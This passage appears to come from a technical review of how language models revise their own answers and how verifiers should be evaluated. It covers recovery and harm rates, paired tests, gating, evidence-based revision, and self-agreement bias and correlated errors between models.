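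Wang separates two sources of noise. Data noise comes from which questions were tested, while prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If each answer is an independent random draw, the variation between questions in a single run already reflects both, so the interval isn't necessarily too narrow as an estimate for new questions. But one run can't show how much of the variation is prediction noise, or whether the same answers would break again. It also misses anything that affects the whole run, such as a different prompt. This omission can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

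Luck also inflates both rates. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, and its review consists of answering again from scratch. On average, the second attempt would repair a third of the wrong answers and break a third of the right ones. The net gain would be zero, so McNemar's test would still work, but a recovery rate of 33% would look like evidence that the model can check its answers.

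Repeated runs can separate these effects. The evaluator runs the pipeline several times, averages the change on each question, and calculates the standard error from those averages. Rerunning only the verifier on saved candidate answers shows how much of the variation comes from the second pass. Answers to the same question are related, so five runs of 3,270 questions do not give 16,350 independent results.

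Wang estimates that a typical paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, can detect a difference of about 8 points from one run, and of 2 to 4 points once averaging over several runs has removed most of the prediction noise. Miller advises against reducing this noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

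Some evaluations combine runs by majority vote instead. *DRBENCHER* (2026) marks each question right or wrong by a vote over three runs, then applies McNemar's test. This is convenient, but it measures the share of questions the model gets right in at least two of the three runs rather than its average accuracy.

Voting can also be part of the system under test. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight solutions and revises each one, then a vote on the revised answers decides the final answer. If revision breaks a right answer in one solution, the score doesn't change as long as the right answer still wins the vote. The table for such a system should therefore compare the vote before revision with the vote after it, since revision can break more individual solutions than it repairs and still improve the voted answers, or the reverse.

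### How often revision hurt across 29 models

Zhang's study covers 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Every model reviewed its own answers. The study has results for 82 of the 87 possible combinations of model and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Revision lowered accuracy | Largest loss | Largest gain |
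|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | −60.9 | +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | −12.1 | +25.6 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | −41.2 | +27.6 |

Revision hurt most often on BoolQ, where most models started between 80% and 90%. However, 12 of the 20 losses there were smaller than one point, and one amounted to a single question. In the largest loss, Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, far below chance for yes-or-no questions. The study counts answers its parser can't read as wrong, and a score that low suggests that many of the revised answers were unreadable, so the loss probably isn't a failure of judgement.

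The largest gains also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, with 381 answers repaired and 44 broken. Its recovery rate was 35.0%, the same as Llama-3.1-70B's on BoolQ, but its harm rate was much worse, at 19.1%. It gained 25.5 points because its first-pass accuracy was so low.

That starting point is suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% on GSM8K in Zhang's study but 91.9% in Yang and colleagues'. The most likely explanation is that Zhang's set-up gave many models little room to reason before answering, so some of the repairs may come from a second chance to work through the problem.

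On Corr2Cause, three models scored exactly 84.77% before revision, and two of them still had that score afterwards. This would happen if they gave the same answer to every question. If so, another model could gain a lot by drifting towards that answer, and the gain would appear in the table as repaired errors. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained the most and ended at 83.7%, close to 84.77%.

If revision had no real effect in any of the 82 comparisons, about four would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) finds that claims about which of several models is better hold up only after both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 82, for a threshold of 0.0006. Llama-3.1-70B's p-value of 0.03 is reasonable evidence for someone who planned to test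 that model, but it is well above the threshold for someone searching through all 82 comparisons.

### Five ways to ask for a review

Zhang also tested whether the wording of the review prompt matters. Eleven models reviewed fixed sets of their own BoolQ answers under five prompts. The neutral prompt was an instruction to check the answer quickly and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two "stay" prompts were stronger instructions to keep the answer, and two "switch" prompts were instructions to abandon it if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

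Average accuracy fell under all five prompts. It fell least under the neutral prompt, and the stronger switch prompts added more breaks than repairs. Because the initial answers were identical, the differences must come from the second pass. Zhang gives no intervals for these averages, so small differences between prompts may be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off with Llama3-8B and reported both rates. On BoolQ, where the model started at 62.3%, the wording was enough to turn a gain into a loss. The last two columns below follow from the rates:

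| Instruction | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question again | 29.8% | 14.0% | 68% | +2.5 |
| Be confident in correct answers | 8.9% | 3.9% | 70% | +0.9 |
| Look for errors | 62.3% | 45.4% | 58% | −4.8 |

Prompting the model to look for errors repaired more than twice as many wrong answers as simply asking again, but it also broke nearly half of the right answers. The verifier prompt that catches the most errors could therefore easily produce the lowest score.

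### Deciding which answers to revise

If a verifier helps on some questions and hurts on others, it might be better to use it selectively. Zhang tested gates, small classifiers that decide before the second call whether to revise an answer. They use features of the first response, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. A gate works if repairs outnumber breaks on most of the questions it sends to the verifier.

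A gate should beat two simpler policies, always keeping the first answer and always revising it. If it beats only the first, the improvement may come from the revision rather than the gate. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% with no revision, 43.0% with revision every time and 43.6% with the gate, so the gate added only 0.6 points of the 26.2-point improvement. According to the reported counts, it blocked 20 of the 44 breaks but also 12 of the 381 repairs, for a net gain of 8 correct answers.

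Gates beat both simple policies in 19 of the 25 BoolQ combinations with a gate result, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The best case was Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, which scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with it and 86.0% with the gate. Most gains were much smaller, and the median improvement over the first answer on BoolQ was half a percentage point. Gates can also block useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B's gate left its Corr2Cause score at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.

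These gate results are weaker evidence than the transition counts. Zhang calls them exploratory because the surviving files do not show that every gate was fitted and tested on separate questions. A gate tuned on its own test questions could easily gain half a point by chance. Zhang also checked the study's records and confirmed the before-and-after scores for only two of the 82 combinations, both on GSM8K. The rest come from summary tables. The models did not all use the same prompts or settings, so differences between them may partly reflect the set-up. The study includes no commercial frontier models.

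An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by fitting the gate on one set of questions, fixing its threshold, and then comparing all three policies on another set with the paired test. The fitting set needs reference answers and enough repaired and broken answers for the gate to learn from. Repairs are scarce near saturation. At 95% accuracy, a verifier with a 35% recovery rate repairs fewer than 18 answers per thousand questions.

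## Choosing what the verifier may see and change

An evaluator can improve a verifier by giving it information that the generator lacked or by limiting the changes it can make. Many recent systems do both, so it is often unclear which one produced a gain. A verifier that receives no new information can improve an answer only if checking the answer is easier than writing it, or if a second attempt happens to go better.

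### Reviewing an answer with nothing new

In the simplest design, a model rereads its own answer without a search engine, another tool or a second model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which is also the source of the GPT-4 example in the previous section.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the reference answers. After each round, the software compared the model's answer with the reference and stopped the review if it was right. They tested the procedure with and without this help, for up to two rounds of review:

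| Model and benchmark | First answer | Reference decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the reference answer decides which answers the model reviews, the model never reviews a right one, so the harm rate is zero and the score cannot fall. The model also gets extra attempts only on the questions it got wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that tried a different option each round would repair half of the errors in two rounds (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). GPT-3.5 repaired 57%, which is only slightly better.

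The verifier's instructions can also introduce new information. With prompts from the Self-Refine paper, review raised the score on CommonGen-Hard, a task of writing text that meets set constraints, from 53.0 to 61.1. But the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and review lowered this to 75.1. An evaluator should check that the verifier's prompt contains no task instructions missing from the generator's.

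The models in those experiments are now very old. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer ones in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), although none is a frontier model of late 2026. One of their tasks was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values is hard, but checking them takes only substitution. Another was a multiple-choice subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions that have no such easy check.

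Every model's score rose on both tasks. The published shares of repaired and broken answers give these recovery and harm rates:

| Model | SAT recovery | SAT harm | HLE recovery | HLE harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

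The SAT results are good evidence that a model can correct itself when checking is easy. The HLE gains are much less convincing. After review, Claude Haiku was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12% of those it had missed, which looks more like answering again than checking. Its score still rose by 2.5 points because its initial accuracy of 11% was just below the break-even point of about 14%, under which review corrects more answers than it spoils.

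The review procedure also differed between the two tasks, since models wrote a separate critique on HLE but not on SAT. A comparison within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, avoids this problem. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy each subtask's answers were to verify. Subtasks with answers rated easier to verify tended to gain more from review (rank correlation 0.65). The ratings may reflect the models' own preferences, but the result supports the same explanation.

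### Pointing the verifier to the error

A model that cannot find its own mistake may still be able to fix it once someone else has found it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 and labelled the first wrong step, if any, in each, mostly by hand. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the first mistake, or reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

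To test correction, the software cut off each faulty solution just before the labelled step. PaLM 2 then wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong.

As a control, Tyen and colleagues also restarted each solution from a random step, which repaired 20.4% of the wrong answers on the same task. Across the five tasks, random restarts repaired between 29% and 59% as many answers as restarts from the true location of the mistake. Knowing the location clearly helped, but a good part of the gain came from having another try.

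The labels also indicate whether a solution contains a mistake at all. The software leaves a solution alone if it has no labelled mistake, which protects many right answers, so the experiment is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic second pass. In simulations, the second pass generally corrected more answers than it broke once the location was right about 60 to 70% of the time. A small classifier that Tyen and colleagues trained to find mistakes located them correctly at most 38% of the time.

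In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent system, Calibrated Answer Repair, which finds likely errors in answers about financial reports without access to the reference answer at test time. It learns from labelled examples which mistakes are common on similar questions, then directs the verifier to a sentence, calculation or table entry. On numerical errors in FinQA, a test of calculations from financial reports, the part it selected overlapped the faulty passage 69% of the time.

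Removing the pointer nearly eliminated the gain in accuracy, even though the verifier still had the same evidence. With the open-weight model Mistral-24B, the full system raised FinQA accuracy from 70.2% to 73.0%, but without the pointer it reached only 70.3%.

### Checking a solution in a fixed order

A structured check gives the verifier a procedure and, in recent mathematics systems, programs for exact calculation. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks each solution in two directions. The backward check starts from the answer and tests it against the conditions of the problem. The forward check divides the solution into ordered claims and tests whether each follows from the ones before it.

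The two checks catch different errors. If a problem asks for every solution of x² = 4 and the model answers 2, substitution confirms the answer, but a forward check can reveal that −2 is missing. When either check fails, the model revises the solution or, if the check was faulty, the plan for checking it. Any change to the solution cancels earlier passes, so BiVerify accepts an answer only when the same version has passed both checks. If it runs out of rounds first, it can return the latest version anyway.

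Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems in seven model settings, for a total of 1,190 answers. It repaired 261 of the 647 wrong answers (40.3%) and broke 22 of the 543 right ones (4.1%), raising accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. The forward check alone repaired 210 and broke 22, and the backward check alone repaired 119 and broke 15. Combining them repaired 51 more answers than the forward check alone, with no increase in the number broken.

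Much of the gain may come from extra computation. With thinking off, BiVerify raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 44.1% to 71.2%, using about 28 model calls and 534,000 tokens per problem. With thinking on, the same model scored 88.8% before any review, and BiVerify left the score unchanged. Turning on thinking therefore helped this model more than adding a verifier. GPT-5.4-mini, however, scored higher with BiVerify and no thinking (70.6%) than with low-effort thinking and no review (50.6%).

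A related system, described in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses only a forward check. Its verifier stops at the first claim that fails, because later steps may depend on it. One model call summarises the error, and another redoes the solution from that point. The system then checks the new version. Across four models with thinking off, it corrected 152 of 393 wrong answers and changed 5 of 287 right answers to wrong ones.

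Passing the check is still weak evidence that an answer is right. Of the solutions that passed the first time, 24.6% were wrong. In one problem, the model had to list every possible remainder of an expression that depends on a whole number n. The verifier tried n from 1 to 50, found the same remainders as the solution, and accepted the solution. But n = 51 gives a remainder that is missing from the list.

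The verifier can also re-solve the problem while appearing to check the draft. Another problem is to count the ways to arrange 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. The draft gave 28. The verifier's program listed every valid arrangement and counted 56, the correct answer, which it could have done without the draft. Neither paper's baselines include a model that solves each problem from scratch with the same tools, so it is hard to say how many of the repairs depended on the draft.

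The better method also depends on the token budget. Zou and colleagues compared their process verification with Self-Refine on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at equal token budgets. With 40,000 additional tokens per problem, Self-Refine led by 59.4% to 54.7%, but with 90,000, process verification led by 65.9% to 61.8%. An evaluator with a small token budget could reasonably prefer Self-Refine, which is also simpler.

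### Searching for evidence about the draft

Rereading a draft will not correct a factual error if the model does not know the right answer. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives the verifier new search results, selected partly using the draft. One example question is who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018.

First, the system searches the web with the question and keeps up to five snippets. The model writes a short answer from them, in this case "Collin Roesler". If it doesn't produce a valid answer, it tries again from memory, and if that fails too, the software supplies a default answer for that type of question.

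The system then searches again with the question, and with the question and draft together. For questions that ask who, where, when, which year or how many, it also searches for the draft alone. Each search can add five snippets to the original evidence. A search for Collin Roesler returns a list of award winners that gives Annick Bricaud as the 2018 winner.

Next, the verifier reads all the evidence and returns three fields: a decision to KEEP or REVISE, a short answer, and one piece of supporting evidence. Its instructions allow a revision only when the evidence strongly supports a different or more exact answer. Here it chooses REVISE and answers "Annick Bricaud".

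Finally, a program without a language model validates the revision. It rejects any revision that:

- is empty, does not answer the question or repeats the draft
- has the wrong form, such as a long clause in place of a name, or a date question answered without a date
- comes with no evidence
- shares too few words with the evidence

The program accepts a revised date or number only if at least one year, month or number in it appears in the evidence. For a name, at least one significant word must appear. The program puts accepted revisions into a standard short form. If it rejects the revision or cannot read the verifier's output, the system returns the draft answer.

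### Results on SimpleQA

Huang and Deng tested CounterRefine on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The baseline used the same model and the same first search, but no second pass. CounterRefine raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7% to 67.7% correct, and GPT-5 from 67.3% to 73.1%.

In the Claude run, it repaired 180 answers and broke 8, for a net gain of 172 answers, or 3.98 points. The paired standard error from the previous section is:

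√(188 − 172²/4,326) / 4,326 = 0.31 points

The 95% interval runs from about 3.4 to 4.6 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gain. For GPT-5, a rougher estimate from the total scores alone, with a standard error of 0.71 points per score, gives an interval of about 4.4 to 7.2 points. Both intervals come from single runs.

Claude's recovery rate was only about 11%, but its harm rate was about 0.3%, so its break-even accuracy was near 97%, far above its starting score. The verifier changed 5.6% of the answers, including about 50 changes that did not affect the score.

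The harm rate is not always this low when the verifier sees new evidence. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 25,870 factual questions from memory and then revised its answers using retrieved passages. With one of the three search methods, it corrected 17.7% of its wrong answers and changed 6.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. When asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, it first correctly answered Anne Boleyn, then switched to Anne of Cleves after retrieving a passage that mentioned both women and identified Boleyn as the second wife.

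Better search did not solve this problem. Reranking keyword search results increased repairs from 10.6 to 13.4 per hundred questions, but breaks fell only from 3.3 to 3.1.

### Whether searching with the draft caused the gain

Huang and Deng propose that searching with the draft brings up evidence that can expose its errors. They tested this on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, by removing or replacing parts of the system. The scores are the share of answers that exactly match the reference:

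| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no second pass | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Full CounterRefine | 76.0% | 71.7% |
| Second search uses only the original question | 76.0% | 71.7% |
| No validator | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Simple reconsideration | 74.7% | 72.0% |

Leaving the draft out of the search made no difference for either model. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. Each question in this version of HotpotQA comes with ten paragraphs, and the first pass already keeps up to ten, so a second search can hardly find anything new, whatever the query.

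The table suggests that much of the HotpotQA gain needs no special search. Just reconsidering the answer gave Claude 4.7 of the 6.0 points and gave GPT-5 slightly more than the full system did.

On SimpleQA, CounterRefine collects up to 15 or 20 snippets before removing duplicates, while the baseline gets 5. The gain could come from the draft-based queries, the additional evidence, or a second attempt at reading the evidence. Huang and Deng acknowledge that their ablation does not fully divide the gain among the system's parts. To separate the effect of the queries from the other two, an evaluator could rerun SimpleQA with the same number of snippets and the same verifier, but take every snippet from searches that leave out the draft.

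Similar caution applies to GPT-5's F1 score on SimpleQA, which rose by 13.5 points, from 58.6 to 72.1, while the share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points. Huang and Deng attribute the difference to F1's sensitivity to wording, since their system shortens the answers it revises. If they are right, part of the F1 gain comes from shorter wording rather than from correcting wrong answers.

But GPT-5's F1 figures do not fit SimpleQA's official definition, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. Under that definition, F1 cannot be lower than the share of all questions answered correctly, yet GPT-5's starting F1 was 58.6 when it answered 67.3% of all questions correctly. Claude's figures do fit the definition. The GPT-5 figures probably use another measure or contain an error, so the 5.8-point gain in correct answers is more reliable than the change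 in F1.

### Free rewrite or gated change

A free rewrite makes most sense when one error invalidates everything after it, as often happens in mathematics, because correcting only that line would leave the rest of the solution wrong. However, the verifier can also damage parts that were already right.

Guo and colleagues measured how revision helps and harms financial answers by counting the separate facts each answer needed. An ordinary check-and-revise pass recovered 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. Calibrated Answer Repair first estimates whether a draft is likely to benefit from repair, then permits only an addition or a local replacement. It recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones.

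The limit on edits seems to matter more than the decision whether to intervene. On FinQA with Mistral-24B, repairing every draft lowered the score by 2.4 points, while removing the edit limit lowered it by 4.0, to 69.0%, which was below the 70.2% of the original answers. Removing the limit also did more harm than repairing every draft with Qwen3-14B on another financial test, though that test had only 135 questions.

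A gate also needs enough information to predict what the verifier will do. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained one on examples of answers that revision had repaired or broken. It beat revising every answer by 1.1 to 1.3 points when it had the question, draft and evidence, but by only about 0.2 points without the evidence. Even with the evidence, it let through 38 to 46% of the harmful revisions.

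A selector may be better than either kind of rewrite. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues had the model write a separate answer from the same evidence without seeing the draft, which avoids anchoring, then trained a selector to choose between that answer and the draft. This beat choosing between the draft and its revision by about 2 points for Llama and about 4 for OLMo 3 7B. Adding the revision as a third option did not improve results significantly.

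### Whether to require evidence

A revision is easier to audit if the verifier must give evidence for it. A reader can compare the new answer with the quoted passage, and a program can block changes that have no support. Quoted passages suit questions about names, dates and quantities. For mathematics, the evidence can be a calculation or a counterexample.

The requirement can also block a correct revision that the model can produce from memory but that doesn't appear in the search results. Matching words is also a weak test of support. In one of its eight harms, CounterRefine changed the date of the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding from May 10, 1999 to May 10, 2000, based on an unreliable timeline. The word "May" in the evidence would have been enough to pass the validator's minimum rule for dates, and Anne of Cleves would pass the rule for names as easily.

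There is little direct evidence that CounterRefine's validator helps. On HotpotQA, removing it left Claude with four fewer correct answers out of 300 and GPT-5 with one more. A net difference of four answers is too small to be significant on the paired test. The validator may still be worth having because it uses few resources, but crediting it with the low harm rate on SimpleQA would require a test there.

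### What happens to malformed output

When the verifier returns an empty, incomplete or unreadable answer, the software can mark it wrong, ask again, or return the draft. Marking it wrong makes sense when measuring how reliable the verifier is on its own. For a system that people will use, returning the draft is usually better, because a formatting failure doesn't mean the draft is wrong.

The fallback can cover more than formatting. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) describes a system that keeps the draft if a revision is cut off, adds a year that isn't in the conversation, or breaks a word limit that the draft had met. Unless the task requires a shorter answer, the revision must also be at least half as long as the draft and keep at least 30% of its numbers. These rules are easy to run, but they would reject a good correction that was much shorter than the draft.

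A verification procedure needs a rule for which answer to return when it reaches the round limit. Agent-guided process verification keeps the current solution if a correction is empty, but if the last check fails and no rounds remain, it returns the latest revision without checking it again. This happened for 88 of the 680 answers, and only 18 of those 88 were right. Returning the original answer might have done better or worse on these questions. An evaluator who saves every version can score both rules without another model call.

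## Testing whether a verifier favours answers like its own

A verifier that is the same model as the generator, or a similar one, tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. This tendency, called self-agreement bias, has several possible causes.

A verifier may miss a mistake because it shares the generator's gap in knowledge or reasons in a similar way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the proposed answer. If the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator, the two answers match and the wrong answer appears to be confirmed. A verifier may also prefer familiar text, such as a solution in its own style, whether or not it would have reached the same answer.

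### Correlated error and favouritism

Two models that share knowledge gaps and reason similarly make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, which is called correlated error. A verifier would accept one of these shared mistakes from any author. A verifier that prefers familiar text shows favouritism, because whether it accepts an answer depends on who wrote it.

Correlated error and favouritism need different tests. To measure correlated error, an evaluator has both models answer the same questions separately and counts the mistakes they share. To measure favouritism, the evaluator gives one verifier wrong answers to the same question from different authors. Better evidence or a more accurate verifier can reduce correlated error, while favouritism is a reason to choose a verifier from another model family.

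In the divisor example, Qwen3-8B repeated Llama's mistake even though it answers the question correctly on its own. This is anchoring, where a verifier follows a draft on a question it would otherwise have answered differently, and neither problem explains it.

### How false positives reduce the gain

Lu and colleagues describe a verifier that only accepts or rejects by two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Self-agreement bias raises the FPR. With A for the accuracy of the generator, which they call the solver, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

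precision = A × TPR / (A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR)

Verifier gain is the difference between this and the solver's accuracy:

verifier gain = precision − A

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right and the verifier accepts 95% of the right answers. The gain then depends heavily on how many wrong answers it accepts:

| | FPR 40% | FPR 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 28 |
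| Precision | 78% | 67% |
| Verifier gain | 18 points | 7 points |

A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

The formula assumes that the solver can resample without limit until the verifier accepts an answer, and that its new attempts vary. Suppose the solver always gets the same 60 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 40. Resampling would then add nothing, but the formula would still give 18 points. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors, and identifies them by drawing 15 more answers and checking that they all repeat the first.

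Real solvers fall in between. Lu and colleagues compared the formula with actual resampling for 144 solver-verifier pairs, and it predicted the gains better with ten attempts than with three. The formula is therefore reasonable for ranking pairs, but less reliable for forecasting points gained.

For a verifier that rewrites answers, TPR and FPR only limit how much the score can change. If it rewrites exactly the answers it rejects, then with an FPR of 40% it rewrites 24 wrong answers and 3 right ones. The score rises by 24 points if every rewrite is right and falls by 3 if every rewrite is wrong. With an FPR of 70%, it rewrites only 12 wrong answers, so the score can rise by at most 12 points. In general, the recovery rate cannot exceed 1 − FPR and the harm rate cannot exceed 1 − TPR. How close the verifier comes to either limit depends on how well it writes answers, which verifier gain does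 not measure.

### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic, common sense and factual knowledge. Their main comparison used the 21 models with post-training, the stage that trains a model to follow instructions and reason. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. The verifier's prompt presented every answer as a student's and did not identify which were the model's own.

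On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Lu and colleagues define model families loosely. They count DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 as separate families, although the "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. If shared origins increase self-agreement, this grouping would make the cross-family advantage look smaller than it is.

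Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and across families they produced smaller gains for those solvers. Lu and colleagues measured this resemblance for 12 of the models by converting each solution to a vector that represents its meaning and calculating how close the vectors of each pair of models were.

A second measure, the probability the verifier assigns to the solver's text, showed the same pattern across families. Lu and colleagues subtracted each solver's average from this measure, so differences in solver strength probably don't explain the pattern. The pattern fits a preference for familiar text, but it also fits correlated error, because a model that assigns high probability to a line of reasoning is likely to reason that way itself.

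Reasoning training seems to widen the difference. In two generations of Qwen models, it made the models better solvers and better verifiers of other families, but raised their FPR on their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models have already checked their work before they answer. They searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "mistake":

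| Family | Outputs with a self-checking phrase |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 96% |
| DeepSeek | 73% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 1–2% |

A keyword doesn't prove that the model checked anything, and four families is a small sample for a correlation. Still, the explanation is plausible and requires no favouritism. If a model corrects the mistakes it can see while answering, the remaining errors are ones it has already failed to notice, and a second check by the same model will miss many of them.

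Two other differences between the settings could produce part of the cross-family advantage. First, a more accurate solver leaves less room for improvement. With the same TPR of 95% and FPR of 40%, raising the solver's accuracy from 60% to 90% reduces the verifier gain from 18 points to 5.5. Second, when a strong model checks other families, most of the answers come from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to find.

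### Strong generators make less visible mistakes

Zhou and colleagues tested the last point directly. They had 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. To compare generators fairly, they measured how often the models rejected wrong answers using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers had a higher FPR on answers from stronger generators. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while a strong model can miss one case early on and then reason consistently to the wrong result.

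Verifiers accepted more right answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. On hard problems, a verifier may reject a right answer because it made a mistake in its own solution. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of these false rejections. Using a stronger verifier did not help much on the hardest problems.

These results matter for benchmark rankings. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. The filtering hid three quarters of the difference between the generators, even though GPT-4o only removed answers and did not rewrite them.

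Some models' mistakes are harder to detect than others', which also complicates any test for favouritism. If Qwen3-32B accepts more of its own wrong answers than of Llama-3.1-8B's, the most likely reason is that its own are harder to spot. The comparison needs another generator about as strong as Qwen3-32B.

### How often different models share mistakes

A verifier from another company can still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared saved answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

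Models from the same company agreed on mistakes more often, by 2 points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face after adjusting for other characteristics. More accurate pairs of models also agreed on mistakes more often. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. An evaluator should therefore compare models' answers before treating the models as independent.

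Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement between models, because unrelated models may choose the same tempting wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

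Kim and colleagues also show how correlated error can look like favouritism. They used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key and grading the other models against them. This method only checks whether two answers match, so it involves no preference for any author or style. Yet it overrated models less accurate than the judge, sometimes much more so when they came from the judge's company. A verifier that solves each question and accepts matching answers would do the same.

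### Whether another family reduces shared errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much independence is worth. Two models judge the same list of false claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

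The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. They then share errors on about 9.8% of the claims, with 4% from the first term and 5.8% from the correlation. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers the total to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving the verifier's error rate to 10% lowers it to 6.3%, so in this example making the verifier more accurate helps more than making it more independent.

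Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different families.

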